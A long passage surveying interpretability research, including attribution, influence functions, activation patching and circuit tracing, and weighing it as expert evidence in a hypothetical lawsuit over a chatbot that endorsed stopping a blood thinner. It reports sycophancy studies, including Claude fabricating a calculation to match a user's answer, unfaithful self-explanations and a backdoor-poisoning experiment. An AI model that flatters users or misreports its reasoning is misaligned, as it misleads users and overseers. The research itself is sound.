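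Recent work on language models gives the critics some support. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) scored 116 internal features, then changed each one and measured the effect. The scores from SHAP and integrated gradients correlated weakly with the size of the effects, at about 0.26 to 0.28, where 1 is perfect, and had no significant correlation with their direction. These figures don't carry over directly to passages of a prompt, but an expert who tells a jury that a sentence pushed the model towards an answer most needs to get the direction right.

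Other researchers have tried to turn the criticisms into routine checks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes a reporting checklist that calls for at least one of Adebayo's tests, a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability. To run one of Adebayo's tests, the family's expert could randomise the weights of a copy of the company's model and repeat her analysis. If the same sentences still stand out, the court can learn little about the company's model from her original result.

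For faithfulness she can use two deletion measures, which *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) sets out. If $x$ is the whole prompt, $r$ is the part that the method ranked highest and $p$ is the probability of the answer,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone})$$

When the model needs both passages, "I feel fine" scores 60 points on each measure, so it was necessary but not enough. When either passage is enough on its own, it scores 0 on each measure, so it was enough but not necessary. The deletion measures therefore separate two cases that the Shapley shares did not distinguish. The paper is mainly about a different risk, that a method may favour certain words or positions regardless of what the model does. An expert can test for this by moving a sentence to another part of the prompt and checking whether its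 score changes in line with the model's answers.

### Training-data attribution and the retraining it tries to predict

The influence of a training example has a clear definition. Train the model again without the example, and measure how much the behaviour changes. Nobody can afford this for millions of examples, so researchers estimate the answer with influence functions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the standard formula for the influence of an example $z$ on a measured behaviour $f$:

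$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

$\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the model's error on the example, $\nabla f$ is the gradient of the behaviour, and $H$ is a table of how the training error curves as the weights change. A positive score predicts that giving the example slightly more weight would increase the behaviour. With $M$ training examples, removing one should change the behaviour by about $-I_f(z)/M$. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has a billion times a billion entries, so practical methods approximate it.

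In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated the influence of training data exactly by working backwards through every step of a recorded training run. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights, then removed random 1% portions of the data and retrained. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual results, while older methods did no better than chance. Accuracy fell as they removed more data. Analysing each output took three to five times as much computation as the training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) looks for ways to share that computation across many outputs.

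MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, also comes closer than older methods to answering the legal question, because it predicts what one specific model would have done with different training data. Older methods predict how newly trained models would behave on average. MAGIC works only if the company kept the order of its training data and the run's starting weights.

The exact calculation has so far worked over short stretches of training. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of a model with 86 million weights, the numbers grew too large for the computer to represent, and after a fix the predictions correlated with retraining at only 0.17 to 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps in a model with 152 million weights, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99. Rankings of individual blocks of text were useless for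 a second run with a different random seed, but the same kinds of data stood out each time. An expert can therefore better support a claim about a category of training data than one about a single document.

Attribution methods can also miss sources when many training documents state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model with four billion weights some invented facts, so that they knew which documents had supplied each one. TRAK, a popular method, found the source about 90% of the time when only one document stated a fact, but found fewer than 10% of the sources when 50 documents did. Simple keyword search did well in both cases. The researchers traced the failure to averaging scores over whole documents, which obscured the few words that mattered, and partly fixed it. On a separate benchmark, retraining without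 the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced factual accuracy by 8% when the usual version ranked them and by 40% when the corrected version did. The researchers still urge caution in high-stakes uses such as copyright.

None of these models was close to the size of a leading commercial chatbot.

### Did rewarding agreement produce the advice?

A chatbot's tendency to agree with users is harder to trace to training data than a fact is. When a chatbot reproduces song lyrics, as in the Munich case, the wording identifies the source. A tendency to agree could come from a hundred thousand training examples, none of which mentions blood thinners.

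In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples, scored each example for its contribution to behaviours such as telling users that their feelings are valid, removed the top-scored 10% or 25%, and retrained. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random, with refusing harmful requests the exception. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top-scored 10% did not make such wording less frequent in the model's outputs. Some of the same methods did work well on a test mixture in which half of the data was known to be bad. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already acquired many of the behaviours and that fine-tuning only brought them out.

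The usual explanation for excessive agreement is preference training, in which people or other models choose between pairs of answers. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if the choices favour answers that accept the user's premise, the training can come to reward agreement itself and then amplify it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often a version of OLMo 3 gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The rate rose from 12% before preference training to 32% after it.

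The family would not find what it hoped for in the data, however. Blank and colleagues found no example in which the preferred answer gave way to a user's mistake. Removing up to 60,000 examples that an attribution method had picked had only weak effects. They found the cause by changing the training itself. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a much smaller, less agreeable model had written the rejected one. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels cut it to 0.6%.

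The family's expert should ask to run this kind of experiment. Starting from the checkpoint before preference training, she would repeat that stage with different pairs or labels and count how often the new model endorses stopping a medicine. This would take far less computing than retraining the whole model, and would show more about the company's choices than any list of influential examples. Results from Luo and colleagues support changing examples instead of deleting them. In four open models, deleting the examples with extreme influence scores, or giving them more weight, had inconsistent effects on how often the model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Rewriting the responses in those same examples had strong, predictable effects. Rewriting is also closer to the but-for test, since a careful company would probably have trained its model on better answers rather than fewer.

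The result might not favour the family. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of excessive agreement on three open models, one of them also a version of OLMo 3. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The two teams defined and measured agreement differently, which may explain much of the gap between their results. If the company's model resembles the ones that Yang and colleagues tested, it would be wrong to blame preference training in the complaint. The company could still be liable, because it also chose the example dialogues used earlier in training.

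### What an expert may say

A reasonable defence of attribution is that many of its failures come from vague questions. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say that an influence score is meaningful only once the analyst has stated which behaviour she is measuring, how she changes the data and how she assumes the model would be retrained. Using a simple image classifier, they showed that changing any of these can change the ranking of training examples, even when the calculation is exact. Two experts with different rankings may therefore both be right, because they answered different questions. If they specified the same question and still disagree, at least one of them has made an approximation error.

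Li and colleagues showed that measuring a behaviour more precisely can make it easier to trace to training data. They trained Qwen3-8B on data that included poisoned examples, which taught it to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. The trigger worked 80.9% of the time. When they measured the behaviour by the model's error on its whole reply, 57% of the examples that one method ranked in the top 5% were poisoned. That share rose to 95% when they used the score of the wrong answer itself. After they removed the top 10% and retrained the model, the trigger worked only about 5% of the time, with little change in ordinary accuracy. The retraining gave evidence that the removed examples caused the behaviour, though a planted trigger is much easier to trace than a general habit of agreeing.

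In the blood-thinner case, the expert could use attribution to choose which sentences to test, then testify about the results: "I ran this conversation 1,000 times as he wrote it and 1,000 times without the words 'I feel fine'. The model endorsed stopping in 70% of the first set and 10% of the second." She should name the baseline and say what happened with other reasonable ones. For training data, she could say which stage of training was repeated, what was changed, how much this lowered the rate, and how much the result varied between runs.

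The expert may not testify that the man was half to blame on the basis of a share of 30 points out of 60. A score near zero does not prove that a sentence he wrote had no effect on the output, because its effects in different contexts can cancel out. If she has only an influence score, with no retraining results to support it, she can call a training example a candidate for further testing, but she has no basis for telling the jury that it caused the advice.

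## Changing the model's internals and tracing circuits

The family blames the company for how the model processed the man's statement "I feel fine." To test that, the expert has to intervene inside the model, because deleting the words from the conversation only tests their effect on its response.

Intervention comes closer to the but-for test than any other method in the field because it changes the model's internals in the conversation at issue. A probe only reads the activations, and an attribution score only estimates what a change would do. Even so, an intervention tests only one link in the family's chain of causation.

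### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in one respect. The expert might write a second version of the conversation in which the man wants to "keep" taking the drug instead of "stop" taking it. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. She runs the original conversation and saves all the activations.
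2. She runs the altered conversation.
3. She runs the altered conversation again, but replaces one component's activation with the one she saved from the original. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

She also needs something to measure. A common choice is the difference between the scores of two possible next words, here "stop" minus "ask". Suppose it is 4 on the original conversation, −1 on the altered one and 3 after patching. The share of the difference that the patch restores is

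$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{altered}}{\text{original} - \text{altered}} = \frac{3 - (-1)}{4 - (-1)} = \frac{4}{5} = 80\%$$

That figure depends on the unit. If "stop" and "ask" were the only possible words, the three scores would correspond to probabilities of about 98%, 27% and 95% for "stop", and the same patch would restore 96% of the difference. Both numbers are correct, but an expert who saw both before choosing one should expect a question about that choice.

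She can also copy the activation in the other direction, from the altered run into the original. Makou and colleagues explain that restoring an activation tests whether the component is sufficient, while corrupting it tests whether the component is necessary. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose that corrupting the same component lowers the score difference only from 4 to 3. Restoring the component recovered 80% of the effect, but corrupting it removes only 20%. The probability of "stop" falls from 98% to 95%, so the component hardly mattered under the but-for test.

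The usual explanation is a backup pathway. A model may have two routes to the same output, each nearly sufficient on its own, or later components may compensate when an earlier one fails. This is the two-fires problem again. Two such components could each restore 80%, for a total of 160%, so nobody should present these figures as shares of blame. Disabling components together can reveal a backup, but a model with 1,000 components has almost 500,000 pairs, and a backup may involve more than two components.

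Ablation is simpler because it needs no second conversation. The expert switches a component off and reruns the original conversation. She might do this by setting the component's activation to zero, to its average over many conversations, or to its value in another conversation picked at random. Makou and colleagues warn that this choice can materially change the result and even which circuit a search finds.

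For example, suppose a component's activation is always between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, and the component adds half its activation to the score of "stop". In the man's conversation, the activation is 5.5. Setting it to zero lowers the score by 2.75, while setting it to the average lowers the score by only 0.25. The larger effect comes mostly from giving the later layers a value they never receive in normal use. In a real network, which is more complex, such a value can make the model produce nonsense, which would also remove the advice to stop the medicine. An expert who reports only that the bad advice disappeared has not ruled this out.

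Steering means adding a chosen pattern to the activations. If $v$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ is its strength, the new activation is

$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses the pattern. Steering can show what a model can be made to do, but almost any model will agree with its user if steered strongly enough. The expert should first measure how strongly the pattern appears in ordinary conversations and keep the steering within that range. Suppressing the pattern in the man's own conversation is much better evidence than adding it to somebody else's, because the family has to show that the pattern influenced the model that evening.

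### Features and the tools that find them

All of this assumes the expert knows what to change. The obvious candidates are neurons, the individual units in the part of each layer that processes each position separately. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

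A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. (It has little in common with the natural language autoencoders that describe activations in sentences.) It rebuilds each activation $a$ as a sum of fixed patterns:

$$a \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

Here $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and active features, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero on any one token. An analyst then reads the passages where a feature is most active and labels the feature, for example "Texas" or "a user asking for reassurance".

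A transcoder works similarly but predicts the output of a step in a layer from that step's input. It therefore describes what the step does, whereas an autoencoder describes only what the activations contain. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a version in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The paper's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its rebuilt outputs had a normalised error of 21.7%.

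### From a replacement model to a graph

Replacing the model's neurons with these features gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. On its own, it is a fairly poor copy of the original. For a small 18-layer research model, their best version chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which the researchers had selected to exclude easy ones.

To study one prompt, researchers correct the copy. They hold the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between positions, at their values from the original model. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real one. The copy's output then matches the original's exactly, but only because the researchers added whatever was missing. An expert who tells a jury that her replacement model "reproduces the chatbot's answer perfectly" would therefore be very misleading,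 even though the statement is true.

The attribution graph shows how the features in the corrected copy affect one another. The contribution of one feature to another is its activity multiplied by the weight between them, and with attention fixed these contributions simply add up:

$$\text{input to feature } t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a feature that makes the model say "Austin" gets an input of 1.2 from "Texas" features, 0.5 from "say a capital" features and 0.3 from error terms. Its total input is 2, of which 15% is unexplained. Error terms have no inputs of their own in the graph, so an analyst cannot trace a path back beyond them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error terms, and they could not trace why Claude refused.

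The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software prunes it, typically keeping a tenth of the features and other nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Analysts then group related features by hand and label the groups. The diagram shown to a reader or juror summarises this pruned graph, which describes a corrected copy of the model.

For that reason, Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by intervening on the original model. Across pairs of features, the graph's prediction of how much one feature influences the other had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. The copy predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over later layers. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported the layer range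 with the largest effect. That's reasonable in exploratory work, but in court the other side should ask for the results at all the layers.

### What Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to a series of short prompts. In the best-known example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. This is evidence that Claude was not simply recalling a similar sentence it had memorised.

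To test this account, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, which made Claude name other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". Circuit evidence is rarely more convincing than this, because the intervention produced a specific new answer that the hypothesis had predicted. Random damage could also stop the model saying "Austin", but it would be very unlikely to produce "Sacramento". However, the graph contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" as well, so the two-step route was only part of the explanation.

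In another example, Claude added 36 and 59. One set of features computed an approximate sum, near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do arithmetic separately. This is another reason to distrust what the chatbot tells the daughter about its motives.

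One of the medical examples is closer to the blood-thinner case. Researchers described to Claude a woman in her thirtieth week of pregnancy with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which one other symptom to check. Claude suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. Features for preeclampsia were active although the word did not appear in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, which points to a gallbladder problem. So an expert can sometimes show that a chatbot's medical answer depended on a diagnosis it never stated. Lindsey and colleagues call this a single brief case study. For a different patient, they could not tell from the graph whether Claude was weighing the possible diagnoses at all.

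The family's lawyers would be more interested in an example about flattery. The researchers gave Claude a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it could not do unaided, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote out what looked like a calculation, but the graph showed it working backwards from the user's 4. Because the last step was to multiply by 5, it reported a cosine of 0.8, which would give 4. When the researchers suppressed the features for the user's answer, the cosine Claude reported moved away from 0.8.

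This is evidence, from inside a commercial model, that a user's stated belief produced the output. But Lindsey and colleagues could not explain why Claude paid attention to the user's number in the first place, which is what the family most needs to prove. They suspected features related to sycophancy, or excessive agreement, but their method holds the attention patterns fixed, so it cannot show what caused them. Ameisen and colleagues report that this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that Claude chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model had identified B as correct.

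A graph also shows only active features, so it can miss why something didn't happen. Claude has features for declining to answer that are active by default, and other features suppress them when the subject is familiar. If the blood-thinner chatbot normally advises patients to ask their doctor, and something suppressed that advice in the man's conversation, the important features would be the inactive ones. The expert would have to find them by comparing his conversation with a similar one in which the chatbot gave the advice.

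Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, and even those capture a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers counted a prompt as a success when they felt they had learned something, and they had no correct answers to check against, so the figure is not an error rate. But a judge could fairly ask the family's expert how many conversations she tried to trace before she found one that worked.

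### Doubts about learned features, and the replies

Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from any text. The overall scores commonly used to grade autoencoders often did not distinguish these from autoencoders trained on real models. An expert therefore cannot defend her features by citing a good score alone, although some features of trained models clearly reflect something the model learned. One possible explanation for the similar scores is that the text itself has structure, much of which a random network preserves. The practical response, as with attribution methods, is to repeat the analysis on a copy of the model with random weights and see what changes.

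Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple linear probes, which need less compute, at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems on which it can measure progress.

Defenders of features can answer that a probe requires the analyst to know what she is looking for. An expert who wants to detect "the user wants to stop a dangerous medicine" should train a probe, but if she has no idea why the model gave the advice, a list of active features may suggest a cause she wouldn't have thought of. Defenders can also answer that an imperfect feature can be useful if intervening on it in the original model has the predicted effect. Both answers seem partly right, but they support using features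 to choose experiments more than they support testifying about the features themselves.

The labels are a weakness in either case. Ameisen and colleagues could check their addition features against every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and found they had mislabelled several when relying on sample passages alone. They wondered how much worse the problem must be for "dozens of gradations of refusal features". A label such as "wants to please the user" can't be checked against a full set of right answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that an analyst can't easily adjust them to fit a contrary result. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring what the interventions did, which helps prevent such adjustments. A court should expect a witness to do the same and to have dated records that show it.

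### The argument about neurons in autumn 2026

The case for learned features rests on the belief that neurons are too tangled to study directly. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. He had helped establish that belief, so the essay was partly a retraction. He re-examined the image model that supplied the classic examples of tangled neurons, and he blames most of the tangling on the model's architecture and on weak tools.

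In early audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Many neurons that appear to mix ideas turn out to have started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He warns that the percentages depend on where one sets the threshold and on what counts as one job.

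Researchers in an Anthropic programme came to a compatible conclusion the next month by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a password-cracking program and for the fourth Gospel, which sounds hopeless until one learns that it adds the word "John" in both. (The program is called John the Ripper.)

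*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion, tested how well a written description of a neuron predicts its behaviour. Given the description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, and a passage about the Titanic is easier to distinguish from random text than from a passage about another ship. In another test, switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in most of the network raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

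If this holds up, it would remove a serious objection to circuit testimony. An expert who traces neurons studies the company's model, not a replica, so she has no transcoder errors to explain. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues had already found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and built a circuit-tracing method on them. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, though the two teams ran different comparisons.

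In a pseudonymous reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Goodfire's figures on switching neurons off come from a single model. The post repeats the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rises about twentyfold. Each neuron in a large commercial model could therefore be easy to describe, but there could be far too many to describe to a jury. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed the work but noted that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished designs.

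Readable neurons would not solve the problem of backups either, because Shone and Dunlap found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons tend to represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

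### How large a model, and how long an answer

Model size is no longer the main obstacle. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3, though Tigges and colleagues ran their detailed published tests on a Qwen model with 35 billion. Circuit searches by repeated patching have mostly used smaller models. Makou and colleagues studied models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, and even in these, repeated searches picked out different connections.

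Length is a harder limit, because an attribution graph explains only one token. In the longer examples that Lindsey and colleagues published, the graph covers a single word of a reply several lines long. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, understanding a circuit takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words. A reply of 150 tokens would need 150 graphs, each on a conversation of several thousand words. That is impractical, so the expert has to choose which tokens matter, and the other side will dispute her choice.

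The token where a word appears may be the wrong one to examine, because the model may have selected the word earlier. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the final word, "rabbit", were already active at the line break before that line. Changing them there changed the ending, and changing them at any other point had no effect. If the chatbot's advice was likewise determined before it wrote "You could", an expert who traces only the word "stop" would find the last step and miss the earlier selection.

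To use *circuit-tracer*, a free software package that builds attribution graphs and runs the interventions, she also needs transcoders already trained for the company's model. If the model is private, only the company could have trained them, unless a court lets the expert do it on the company's machines. That would be expensive, so a judge would have good reason to ask whether using neurons or plain patching would be enough.

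Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding models towards immediate safety work, including forensic investigation of real incidents. Investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of the context drove its decision, and a court would ask similar questions. The company's lawyers could quote the shift away from full understanding as an admission that full explanation is out of reach, while the family's lawyers could quote the passage on forensic work as evidence that a leading developer relies on these methods when something goes wrong.

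### Interventions in the blood-thinner case

The family's strongest experiment would reduce the model's tendency to agree during the man's conversation. The expert must first identify that tendency from other conversations and measure its usual strength when a user has expressed no preference. She then reduces it to that level just before the reply and generates 1,000 replies. If the model endorses stopping in 20% of them, compared with 70% without the change, then on the same assumptions as the earlier calculation, about $(70 - 20)/70 = 71\%$ of the endorsements depended on the tendency, which is above the civil standard for this one link.

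The company will say that her edit just broke something in the model. She should therefore try random changes of the same size, which ought to leave the rate near 70%. She should also check that the edited model still answers medical questions correctly and still agrees with patients who are right, such as a man who says he wants to *keep* taking his blood thinner. If it doesn't agree with them, she may have removed its ability to agree with anyone.

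Suppose the rate falls only from 70% to 66%. This helps the company only if its expert can show that the same intervention reduces agreement in other conversations and that no backup pathway took over in this one. Without those checks, the small drop could mean either that the intervention failed or that the mechanism it targeted had little effect on the model's answers.

The company could make a stronger case with a positive finding of its own. Suppose the man used an obscure brand name, and the company's expert patches in activations from an otherwise identical conversation that uses the drug's common name. If the endorsement turns into a warning, that would suggest the model had failed to recognise the drug and that sycophancy had little to do with its answer. This would damage the theory in the family's complaint, but it would also give the family another, since a chatbot that gives advice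 about drugs it does not recognise may be defective too.

If the company removed the model's representation of the man's wish to stop and the endorsement disappeared, that would prove very little. A model that agrees with its users too readily would react the same way, because it would have been agreeing with his wish.

None of these experiments settles what happened over several evenings. By the last evening, the model's input included its own earlier replies, and if those already leaned towards stopping, they may have led to a similar final reply. Suppressing the model's tendency to agree at the final reply could then have no effect, even though that tendency had shaped the whole conversation. The expert can repeat the intervention at each reply, with everything before it held fixed, and report where it makes a difference. She cannot suppress the tendency from the first evening and rerun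 the conversation, because the man would have read different answers and nobody knows what he would have typed in response.

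## Checking whether another analyst would reach the same finding

Two experts who trace circuits in the same model can reach different explanations only because they chose different, equally reasonable settings for the analysis. Jurors deciding between the explanations would then be choosing between two sets of settings, probably without realising it.

### One model, one task and 15,840 analyses

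In August 2026 a researcher published a test of how often this happens. It was written with European regulators in mind rather than courts, since the EU's AI Act requires companies to document how high-risk systems reach their decisions, and circuits are an obvious source of evidence. The test used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, on a task that circuit researchers have studied for years. The model should complete a sentence such as "Ann and Tom were in the kitchen, and Tom handed a cup to" with "Ann".

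The researcher listed seven choices an analyst has to make, including the search objective, the value that replaces a switched-off activation, the metric and the random seed. Every option came from published software. Combining the options gave 15,840 complete analyses, and the researcher put the plan in a public repository before running them. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a standard statement about the model, covering points such as the circuit's size and the range of layers it spanned, so differences in wording could not affect the comparison.

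The flip rate is the share of all pairs of analyses whose statements differ. The modal share is the share of analyses that give the commonest statement. If $N$ analyses produce statements and $n_c$ of them give statement $c$,

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \sum_c \frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}, \qquad \text{modal share} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Suppose ten analyses split 5, 3 and 2 among three statements. They form 45 pairs, of which 10 + 3 + 1 = 14 agree and 31 disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 0.69. The modal share is 5/10, or 0.5.

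In the real test, only 7,561 analyses produced a statement. The others failed a rule the researcher had set in advance or did not run. One of the software's seven documented search objectives did not work on the software's own standard task. Among the analyses that produced a statement, the flip rate was 73.2% and the modal share was 41.1%. The two most common statements contradicted each other.

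Some of this disagreement is easy to remove. When the researcher used the same metric throughout, the flip rate fell to 59.4%. When the researcher compared only circuits of equal size and reduced the statement to the range of layers, it fell to 27.1%. That figure understates the disagreement among smaller circuits, because it includes very large circuits whose statements never differed. Among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, between 34% and 58% of equal-sized pairs led to different statements.

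Up to 200 connections, the circuits found by the searches disagreed with one another less often than random selections of the same size. With 10 connections, for example, 45% of pairs of real circuits disagreed, compared with 73% of random pairs. From 500 to 2,000 connections, real circuits disagreed more often than random ones, because random selections of that size mostly gave the same statement as one another. At 5,000 and above, no pairs of either kind disagreed, so a judge should give little weight to two experts' agreement about very large circuits.

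The 73% figure can't be applied directly to a commercial chatbot, because the researcher tested one small model on one task and could not predict whether larger models would do better or worse. The calculation gives all the surviving analyses equal weight, although an experienced analyst would probably prefer some to others. On the other hand, it leaves out defensible methods that the software doesn't offer. The researcher had registered a repeat of the test on Pythia-160m, a model of a different design, but had not run it when the study appeared.

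### More than one correct answer

Analysts with perfect data could still disagree, because a network can contain several circuits that are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Researchers had already shown this in small networks trained on toy tasks. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for it in ordinary language models. A Goodfire demonstration prompted the study. In it, removing 18 neurons from a Qwen model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba".

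Yavuz picked 12 neurons for each question in a set of similar two-step questions and replaced their activations with values from a simpler question, such as who a film's main character is. In three small models, this changed the preferred answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 and found that a few neurons were usually enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

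Two experts could therefore name entirely different neurons in the blood-thinner chatbot, and both could be right that their neurons were enough to change the advice, but neither could properly call hers *the* cause. Alternative groups of neurons were more common when the model had been unsure, appearing in 13 of 15 low-confidence cases and 4 of the 13 others. Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirming.

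Another of Yavuz's experiments shows a weakness in a control that experts often use. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because those values hardly varied between questions. The model needed the neurons to answer, but there was no sign that they carried information specific to Paris. An expert who sets some neurons to zero and sees the dangerous advice disappear should therefore repeat the test with values from other medical conversations.

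### Different samples and different search methods

An expert usually finds a circuit by averaging over a set of example prompts, so a different set can give a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with a standard technique called the bootstrap. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original, so that some prompts appeared twice and others not at all, and repeated the search on each.

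The study compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits with ten connections each, six of them shared, score 6/14, or 0.43. Over three models and three tasks, the average for bootstrapped circuits was 0.56. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average of 0.80. Changing the analyst's settings could change them much more. In a Llama model with a billion weights, one combination of settings produced a circuit that scored only 0.09 against the most typical one.

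Part of the variation comes from the model itself. Even with exact calculations on GPT-2 small, a connection's importance typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. The faster approximations that most analysts use added more noise. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the existence of several valid circuits in one network. More prompts and better approximations could reduce the instability, but would not leave the network with only one valid circuit. The team also found that circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, which suggests that larger models may not solve the problem.

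The choice of search method can affect which circuit an analyst finds more than the choice of task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran two established methods on newer models with up to four billion weights. The circuits the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while the circuits one method found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56.

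In circuits made of attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, switching off another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as switching off the task's own circuit. With one method, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points. The family's expert might find an "agreement circuit", switch it off and see the advice vanish, even though switching off the model's circuit for adding numbers would have had the same effect. She can test for this by also switching off the circuits for several unrelated tasks.

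Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they changed from one example to the next. In a typical case, only about 4% of the neurons in one example's circuit appeared in at least half of the circuits for that task. Such a circuit might describe the man's conversation well without supporting any general statement about how the model gives medical advice.

### The same circuit with different scores

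Experts usually defend a circuit with a faithfulness score. They switch off everything outside the circuit and calculate how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. A score of 100% means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model.

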